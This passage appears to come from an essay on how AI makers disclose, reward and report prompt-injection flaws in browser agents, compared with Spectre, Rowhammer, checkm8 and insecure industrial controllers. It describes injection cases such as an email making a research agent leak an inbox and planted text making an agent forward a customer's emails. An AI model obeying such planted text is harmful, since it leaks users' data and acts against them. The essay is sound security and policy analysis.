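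CVE counts are therefore a bad way to compare makers. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE numbers for problems on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). In June 2025, researchers reported a flaw called ShadowLeak, which resembled EchoLeak. An email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research leak the contents of an inbox. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and an employer's monitoring might not show it. OpenAI fixed the flaw by early August. Under the policy it adopted that November, such a flaw would normally get no number, so Microsoft's list of numbered flaws can grow while OpenAI's stays short for reasons unrelated to security. OpenAI's refusal to assign a number isn't final. Once a flaw is public, a maker has 72 hours to assign one, after which a higher body in the CVE Program decides.

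### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The table gives each company's position on injections. Its sources are OpenAI's March 2026 announcement, coverage of Google's October 2025 programme, Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* as revised in April 2026, and the way Anthropic handled the reports above.

| Company | Injections it accepts | What it excludes or has declined |
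|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A third party's text hijacks a victim's agent at least 50% of the time and causes harm or a leak | Jailbreaks; policy bypasses without demonstrable impact |
| Google | Indirect injections that act on a victim's account or steal data | Jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | Injections that affect someone other than the attacker | Flaws already widely known; categories for which it is investigating broad mitigations |
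| Anthropic | Koi's report, through the bounty platform HackerOne | LayerX's report, as outside the threat model |

The bug bounty programmes broadly agree that an injection counts when it harms somebody else. Google's examples include a planted instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. Google also merged its rewards for abuse and for security flaws into one table, SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports, so researchers no longer have to establish which of the two they found before being paid. OpenAI (2026) also accepts reports that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability.

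OpenAI's requirement that a reported attack work at least 50% of the time lets its staff reproduce the attack without hundreds of tries, but the requirement doesn't account for how many users are harmed. If 10,000 agents read a page and 20% of them obey it, 2,000 users have a hijacked agent, yet the attack doesn't qualify. OpenAI's example of a fully developed attack, the memo about a restructuring, worked half the time and would only just qualify.

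Microsoft's exclusions are potentially wider. Prompt injection is certainly known to "the wider security community", and Microsoft is presumably always investigating broad mitigations for it, so the company could decline almost any injection report under one rule or the other. It doesn't seem to apply the rules that broadly, since it says only that such issues typically earn nothing, and it reviews each report. Microsoft's separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product that EchoLeak affected, ran for only a month in early 2026 and was open only to participants in a hacking event. That programme also paid nothing for flaws that Microsoft addressed by changing only the documentation, such as by improving a warning.

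Companies do have reason to limit which reports they accept. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google stopped taking product reports in its open-source bounty, a separate programme, after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. If every successful injection earned a payment, anyone with an automated attacker could produce them in bulk. OpenAI has moved towards paying more for the rarest finds, raising its top reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

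OpenAI asks researchers who report a flaw not to publish while it works on a fix, and it keeps the flaw private until "a solution or sufficient mitigation" is in place. This policy is awkward for a flaw with no known fix, because OpenAI decides what is sufficient. An outsider can test whether a patch for an ordinary bug works, but a partial defence against a whole family of attacks could stay insufficient for years.

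Reports of a shared weakness also need to reach more than one company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that four did not coordinate with other organisations. Someone whose attack works on several companies' agents generally has to fill in each company's form. The paper's alternative sends one report to several recipients and accepts hazards and incidents as well as vulnerabilities, so the report still reaches the others if one company considers the flaw outside its threat model.

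### The EU's duty to report exploited flaws

Companies choose what to put in a system card or a bounty, but since September 11, 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to tell the authorities when they learn of an actively exploited vulnerability. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. The duty also covers products that went on sale before the Act's other requirements begin.

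Suppose someone plants an instruction on a shopping site, and the browser extension from the earlier example obeys it and forwards a customer's emails:

1. The customer complains, and the log shows the planted text followed by the agent's action. The maker now has reliable evidence. A text that the safeguards blocked would not count, nor would a researcher's good-faith test, so EchoLeak and ShadowLeak would not have triggered the duty on what is publicly known.
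2. Within 24 hours the maker sends an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA through a shared platform.
3. Within 72 hours it adds general information about the flaw, the attack and any measures that users can take.
4. It must also inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users.
5. It sends a final report within 14 days of having a corrective or mitigating measure.

Unlike the ordinary routine, this procedure can finish without a fix, because the last step requires only a mitigation. It is unclear what counts as one vulnerability. If the vulnerability is prompt injection itself, the maker could report it once and argue that later hijacks add nothing new. If every text that hijacks an agent is a separate vulnerability, the 8,000 hijacks a year in the earlier invented example could require up to 22 early warnings a day, though far fewer if one popular page caused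 most of them. Reporting each new technique or route would be more sensible and would match how the CVE catalogue works in practice.

The reporting duty, like the rest of the Act, generally doesn't cover an agent that people use only through a web page. It begins when the maker becomes aware of an attack, so a company that keeps few logs will have less to report, and users may never complain about a hijack that is hidden from them. The reports go to authorities, so buyers won't necessarily see them. Still, the penalties reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and ENISA could eventually publish the totals that companies have not.

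### Candour and self-protection

The companies can fairly say they have been more open about this flaw than software makers usually are about theirs. People who know that an agent can be hijacked may keep it away from their bank accounts, and researchers can work on a problem that nobody denies. Anthropic has also published unflattering results, including the high attack rates for Mythos 5 without safeguards and for Opus 4.5 on a harder test. It would have had no reason to publish them if it only wanted legal cover.

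One objection to disclosure is that it can make the maker more comfortable without making the user safer. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimate was too high. When the advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. Estimating the value of coins is very different from selling software, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that a frank warning leaves its reader better protected.

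Openness about flaws can also mean that fewer of them are officially listed. The CVE rules allow a default configuration to go without a CVE number if it is consistently documented and widely known, and Microsoft's bounty typically pays nothing for flaws that are already widely known. A maker that describes a danger often enough can then treat a new example of it as expected behaviour.

An outsider can roughly tell the two motives apart by what the company risks when it discloses the flaw. The first test is whether it publishes a claim that could prove wrong, such as an attack success rate with the number of attempts, instead of saying only that "new attacks may succeed." It also matters whether the company keeps publishing the same measurement after a bad result, and whether buyers see it before they pay. The most demanding test is whether the company accepts part of the loss when its figure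 proves too low. Anthropic's system cards do well on the first test, but its consumer terms fail the last because they cap the company's liability and make users cover its legal costs.

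## How hardware and software makers handled flaws they could not patch

AI companies are not the first to sell products with a flaw they can't patch. Makers of processors, memory chips, phones and factory controllers have all done it, and some of their responses are now more than ten years old. Five questions make the cases easier to compare:

1. Could the maker remove the cause in products it had already sold?
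2. What reduced the harm?
3. Who paid for that, in money, speed or lost functions?
4. What did users hear about it?
5. Did the next generation remove the cause?

### Spectre and the price of speed

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of processor flaws that let a program read data it isn't allowed to access. Both arise from the way fast processors work ahead. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) explains that a processor guesses which path a program will take and starts on it early, a technique called speculative execution.

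A program may have to check that a requested position lies inside a list before reading it. If the length of the list is in slow main memory, the processor predicts that the check will pass and reads the position before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the result and goes back to its last checkpoint. The discarded work still leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data, and a program can detect them by timing its own reads. Designers had assumed that discarding the result made wrong predictions harmless.

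Meltdown arose because some processors checked permissions too late, and designers could correct that in new chips. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) found Spectre-type flaws far more resistant to countermeasures.

*Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), written by a team at Google, argues that Spectre is a fundamental design flaw and not a bug. A processor has a state that programs are supposed to see and a hidden internal state, such as what is in the cache. Two runs can end with identical visible results but different caches, and any clock that picks up the difference leaks information. Most optimisations work by making some hidden states faster than others, so a processor without such differences would lose much of its speed. Prompt injection has a similar origin, since an agent is useful largely because one model can read any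 text and act on it.

Chip makers issued updates to microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, and operating systems added their own defences. *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) measured how much these measures slowed eight processors released between 2014 and 2021. On a test that constantly calls on the operating system, the slowdown fell from over 30% on older Intel chips to under 3% on the latest ones, because Intel had fixed Meltdown and some related flaws in hardware. On a browser test, it stayed between 15% and 25%, because even the newest chips still had the flaws that made those defences necessary. Programs that mostly did calculations barely slowed down.

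The slowdown affected owners of existing computers. In its first statement, in January 2018, Intel rejected the words "bug" and "flaw" and predicted no significant slowdown for the average user. The CERT Coordination Center, a vulnerability clearing house at Carnegie Mellon University, at first advised people to replace the processor, then advised installing updates instead. American buyers sued Intel over the flaws and the slowdown, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2022.

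Some defences slowed computers so much that operating systems left them off by default. Linux applies the defence against Speculative Store Bypass, a later variant, only to programs that request it. Hyperthreading lets two programs share a processor core, and Linux leaves it on even on chips where this exposes data. According to Behrens, developers considered that risk acceptable given the difference in performance. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, a 2022 proposal for a Linux Plumbers Conference talk, called the slowdown from complete mitigation unacceptable in realistic use. AI companies make the same kind of trade-off between security and speed when they decide how often an agent should stop and ask for approval.

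### Why Google turned to isolation

Browsers were especially exposed because they run code from every site a user visits, often with several sites' data in the same process. (A process is a running program with its own area of memory.) Mcilroy and colleagues tried to protect Chrome by changing the code that its JavaScript engine generates, and measured the effect on a standard benchmark:

| Defence | Type of wrong prediction it addresses | Slowdown |
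|---|---|---|
| A barrier instruction at every branch | Whether a safety check will pass | 2.8 times |
| Retpoline, a detour that avoids predicted jumps | Where a jump leads | 1.52 times |
| Forcing list positions into the permitted range | Whether a position is inside a list | 10% |
| Blanking the address of any read that follows a wrong prediction | Whether a safety check will pass, including checks on data types | 19% |

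None of these defences was comprehensive. The researchers could prove that the last one worked against the type of error it targeted, but only for a simplified model of a processor, and real designs are proprietary. Speculative Store Bypass, in their words, "defeats everything we could think of." Browser makers had also made their clocks less precise, but an attacker can amplify a tiny time difference until a coarse clock registers it. The defences were also fragile, and one engineer improving the JavaScript engine's compiler removed some of them by accident. Protecting the browser's own code would have required the same work on millions of lines.

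Mcilroy and colleagues concluded that software alone could not keep data in one process confidential from untrusted code in the same process. Google therefore turned to Site Isolation, which gives each website its own process. A malicious page may still be able to read everything in its process, but the user's bank details are no longer there. In the expected-harm formula, E × p × L, Site Isolation greatly reduces L but has little effect on p.

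*Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (Reis, 2018) described the attack in plain terms and told users that Google had turned on Site Isolation for 99% of them on desktop computers, leaving it off for 1% for comparison. Users didn't have to find a setting or judge a warning. According to the post, Site Isolation used 10–13% more memory. Because it gave much stronger protection, Google also planned to restore the precise clocks it had removed from Chrome.

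*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) reports that the project took almost 450,000 lines of code and slowed page loading by less than 2.25%. Google was lucky to have begun it years before Spectre was disclosed, as a way to contain ordinary browser bugs. Mozilla started its version in April 2018 and began rolling it out in 2021. The Hacker News (2021) described the existing Spectre patches at that time as a "band-aid".

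Site Isolation has gaps. Pages under the same registered domain can share a process, and in 2021 academics demonstrated an attack called Spook.js that exploited this. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* lists it as the default on Android only for sites that users log into. Site Isolation also relies on the operating system and the chip to keep processes apart, and researchers have repeatedly broken those defences.

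In 2025 *Branch Privilege Injection*, a paper from ETH Zurich, reported an attack that bypassed Intel's hardware protections and leaked protected memory on six generations of processors. In a customer notice also titled *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025), Intel recommended an update and said its effect on speed was within normal variation. The Zurich team measured a slowdown of up to 2.7% on one processor, according to HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short*.

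The next bypass came in 2026. Several defences clear or separate the processor's record of past predictions before sensitive code uses it. Trujillo and Yan showed in *TONTOU* that an attacker can sometimes corrupt the record again in the short interval before the code uses it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that their program read the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts on an AMD machine with all the default defences on. Linux developers have since released a patch for this technique, but the processor still executes instructions speculatively.

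### Rowhammer and the limits of detection

Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in tightly packed rows. Repeatedly activating one row can flip bits in neighbouring rows (*PVAC*, 2026), an effect called Rowhammer that researchers described in 2014. A program can use it to alter memory it has no permission to write to, and nobody can move the rows further apart in a chip already sold.

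Memory chips have to recharge every row at regular intervals. In 2015 computer makers such as Apple and Lenovo issued updates that shortened the interval, which used more power and slowed the machines somewhat. Memory makers then built a more selective defence, called target row refresh, into DDR4, the next generation of chips. It is meant to detect rows in heavy use and recharge their neighbours early. The makers advertised some products as free of Rowhammer.

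This memory defense works much like an input classifier for prompt injection, and it failed in a similar way. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), the tracker for each bank of memory typically has only 4 to 28 entries, so an attacker can choose a pattern of activity that the tracker misses.

A program can activate rows in one bank about 620,000 times before a full recharging cycle ends, according to the DDR5 figures in *From Fleet to Lab* (2026). In 2020 researchers found chips in which about 4,800 activations were enough to flip a bit, compared with about 139,000 in chips from the early 2010s. Newer chips had become more sensitive because manufacturers had packed the cells closer together. At 4,800 activations each, 620,000 would cover 129 rows, far more than the tracker can follow. This is a rough calculation that shows only the scale, because the figures come from different kinds of chip.

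DDR5 added a command that gives the chip extra time to recharge threatened rows. Researchers bypassed target row refresh on DDR5 as well. *MORDOR* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on attacking graphics processors using the new command. A later design, per-row activation counting, gives every row its own counter. *QPRAC* (2025) is one of several attempts to make this design secure and practical.

Counting every row's activity lets makers enforce a limit instead of guessing which behaviour is suspicious. *From Fleet to Lab* calls a design secure only if it guarantees that activity between recharges never exceeds the safe number, even against an attacker who knows the whole design except the output of any random number generator. This test is stricter than the ones most AI companies apply to their classifiers. The guarantee does not cover RowPress, a related effect that needs a separate defence, and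 it holds only if the maker has judged the safe number correctly.

Users have had to supply some of the protection themselves. In July 2025, Nvidia urged customers to turn on error correction after researchers flipped bits in one of its graphics processors, according to The Hacker News. The attack could cut an AI model's accuracy from 80% to below 1%. The researchers estimated that error correction slowed some AI work by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory.

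### checkm8 and boot code that nobody can change

The first code an iPhone runs at startup is permanently stored in the processor. Apple makes it read-only so that attackers can't replace it, but this also means Apple can't fix it. In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in this code that affected every iPhone from the 4S to the X.

The harm was limited because an attacker needs the phone in hand and connected to a computer, and restarting it undoes the attacker's changes, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion write for the CERT Coordination Center. Without the user's passcode or fingerprint, the attacker can't read data protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards encryption keys. Apple had built this protection years earlier, and it reduced the damage from a flaw in another part of the phone.

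No update could remove the flaw, so the only guaranteed remedy was buying a new device. In *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), the security firm Trail of Bits strongly urged journalists, activists and politicians to buy a phone with a newer processor, and advised everyone to use a long passcode with letters. It also noted that the iPhone 8, one of the affected models, was still on sale. Apple kept selling it until April 2020, about six months after the flaw became public.

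Apple's next processor, the A12, did not have the checkm8 flaw. But in June 2026 researchers published usbliter8, an exploit for a different flaw in the boot code of the A12 and A13. Like checkm8, it requires physical possession of the phone and exploits a flaw that nobody can patch, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026). People who had followed the 2019 advice and bought an iPhone XS or 11 therefore had a phone with an unpatchable flaw again. The security vendor GajShield reports that the A14 and later chips appear not to have this flaw. Apple could remove each flaw from the next design, but it couldn't be sure that the new permanent code had no new flaws.

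### Factory controllers without passwords

Industrial controllers open valves, run pumps and switch power lines. Many execute any correctly formatted command that reaches them, because engineers designed the controllers' communication protocols for isolated networks and left out any check on the sender. This missing check is a simpler form of the confused deputy problem.

In 2012 a research project called Basecamp described industrial control equipment as "insecure by design". A decade later the security firm Forescout published a set of findings called OT:ICEFALL, which eventually grew to 61 vulnerabilities at 13 manufacturers. Of the affected product families, 74% had some form of security certification. Many such flaws had never been given CVE numbers, the standard catalogue identifiers for vulnerabilities, which made it harder for operators to manage the risk. One industry executive still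 objected that these design choices "were never really meant to be CVEs", according to Tech Newsday's *Many OT products are ‘insecure by design,’ say researchers* (2022).

Customers had to provide most of the protection themselves. CISA (2022) published notices with baseline mitigations, and CPO Magazine described the main options as dividing up the network and monitoring its traffic. Some controllers also have a physical key switch that blocks reprogramming, but this deterministic control doesn't help if a busy customer leaves it in the wrong position. In 2017, malware called Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, where someone had left the switch in the position that allowed changes.

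Unlike prompt injection, this class of flaw has a fix. A controller can reject any command that lacks a valid cryptographic signature. Secure versions of common protocols have existed since the early 2000s, yet many operators still don't use them. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that CISA interviewed operators to find out why. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the original purchase, sometimes plus a licence fee. Some protective equipment has to receive messages within three milliseconds, and operators feared that checking signatures would take too long. They also worried that an expired certificate would block a safety message.

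For two decades, manufacturers sold secure communication as an optional extra, and much of the equipment still runs without it. The cost and risk of adding it "land on the operator", according to Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026). Many operators therefore prefer to isolate the network, which they can budget for more easily. CISA now urges manufacturers to include secure communication by default.

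### The cases beside AI agents

| | Spectre | Rowhammer | checkm8 | Industrial controllers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the maker remove the cause after sale? | No | No | No | Sometimes, with costly upgrades | No, although it can replace the model |
| What reduced the harm? | Separate processes, updates to software and microcode | Extra recharging, error correction | The Secure Enclave, the need for physical access | Divided networks, key switches | Training, classifiers, approval prompts, sandboxes |
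| Who paid? | Users in speed and memory, makers in engineering | Makers in circuitry, customers in speed and capacity | Owners who bought a new phone | Operators | Makers for defences, users for most losses |
| What did users hear? | Install updates; Google also explained Site Isolation | At first that new chips were immune, later to turn on error correction | Replace the phone or use a longer passcode | Fence off the equipment | The risk is not zero; supervise the agent |
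| Did the next generation remove the cause? | Meltdown yes, Spectre no | No, and chips became more sensitive | Yes, but the next two chips had a similar flaw | A fix exists, but many don't use it | Not so far |

The most obvious difference is that Intel and Apple found out about these flaws after selling millions of devices, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI launched browser agents knowing that strangers could hijack them. But not knowing excuses only the first generation of hardware. Google's researchers told chip makers about Spectre in June 2017, and Intel launched new desktop processors that October, before the public knew. Every later generation went on sale after this class of flaw was public. AMD's *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* (August 2026) listed all of the company's "Zen" processors as affected by new work on the oldest Spectre variant,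 and referred customers to existing guidance.

This is a weak precedent for AI companies to cite when they sell a product with a known flaw, because people could not have stopped buying processors in 2018 while engineers looked for a fix. Hardly anyone depended on a browser agent in August 2025, so waiting would have caused much less disruption.

Spectre is also harder to exploit than injection. An attacker has to run code on the victim's machine and know the chip in detail. Trujillo and Yan's program leaked about five bytes a second. No major theft has been publicly traced to Spectre, so leaving off some defences that slow computers down looks reasonable in hindsight. An injection needs only text that an agent will read, and someone with no technical training can copy a text that works. The low harm from Spectre so far is therefore poor evidence that the harm from injection will stay low.

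AI companies can deploy mitigations much more easily than hardware makers can. The checkm8 flaw can't be fixed for the life of the phone, but an AI company can replace the model behind every agent overnight. The new model has the same underlying weakness, so the replacement only improves the mitigation. The company can also change the software around the model for everyone at once, as Google did with Chrome, without having to persuade thousands of factories to buy new equipment.

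Isolation is also harder to apply to agents than to browsers, because an agent's tasks often cross the boundaries that isolation would enforce. Site Isolation could separate websites with little disruption because the web's rules already barred most sites from reading each other's data. But an agent asked to find a dentist's appointment in an email and add it to a calendar has to carry information from one to the other. CaMeL, which keeps planning separate from untrusted text, made agents fail noticeably more tasks, while Site Isolation barely delayed pages. Task failures and page delays aren't equivalent measures, but isolation clearly interferes more with a product whose purpose is to connect separate sources of information.

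### Which defences lasted

These four cases support limiting what an attacker can reach over recognising attacks, but they were chosen for their resemblance to prompt injection and can't establish a general law. Researchers broke target row refresh on two generations of memory because it had to detect suspicious activity. Site Isolation and the Secure Enclave still reduced the harm after attackers got in, because the most valuable data was kept elsewhere.

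Isolation has also failed. The Zurich team bypassed Intel protections meant to separate programs of different privilege inside the processor, and Trujillo and Yan defeated a similar separation. In those designs, the secret and the attacker still shared hardware, and the mechanism between them had to work perfectly. The closest equivalent for an agent is a model that reads a stranger's text while it has access to the user's inbox, with a classifier in between. Removing that access gives more durable protection, if the task can be done without it.

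Makers also did more of the work themselves when they changed the architecture. Google's engineers rebuilt much of a browser, though the new design used more memory on users' computers. When the protection was a setting, a new purchase or a divided network, customers had to arrange it themselves or go without. Makers of browser agents already take both approaches. Anthropic leaves users to set up a separate browser profile, while OpenAI builds that separation into its dots. OpenAI's design costs the company more to run, but it protects new users who never read a help page.
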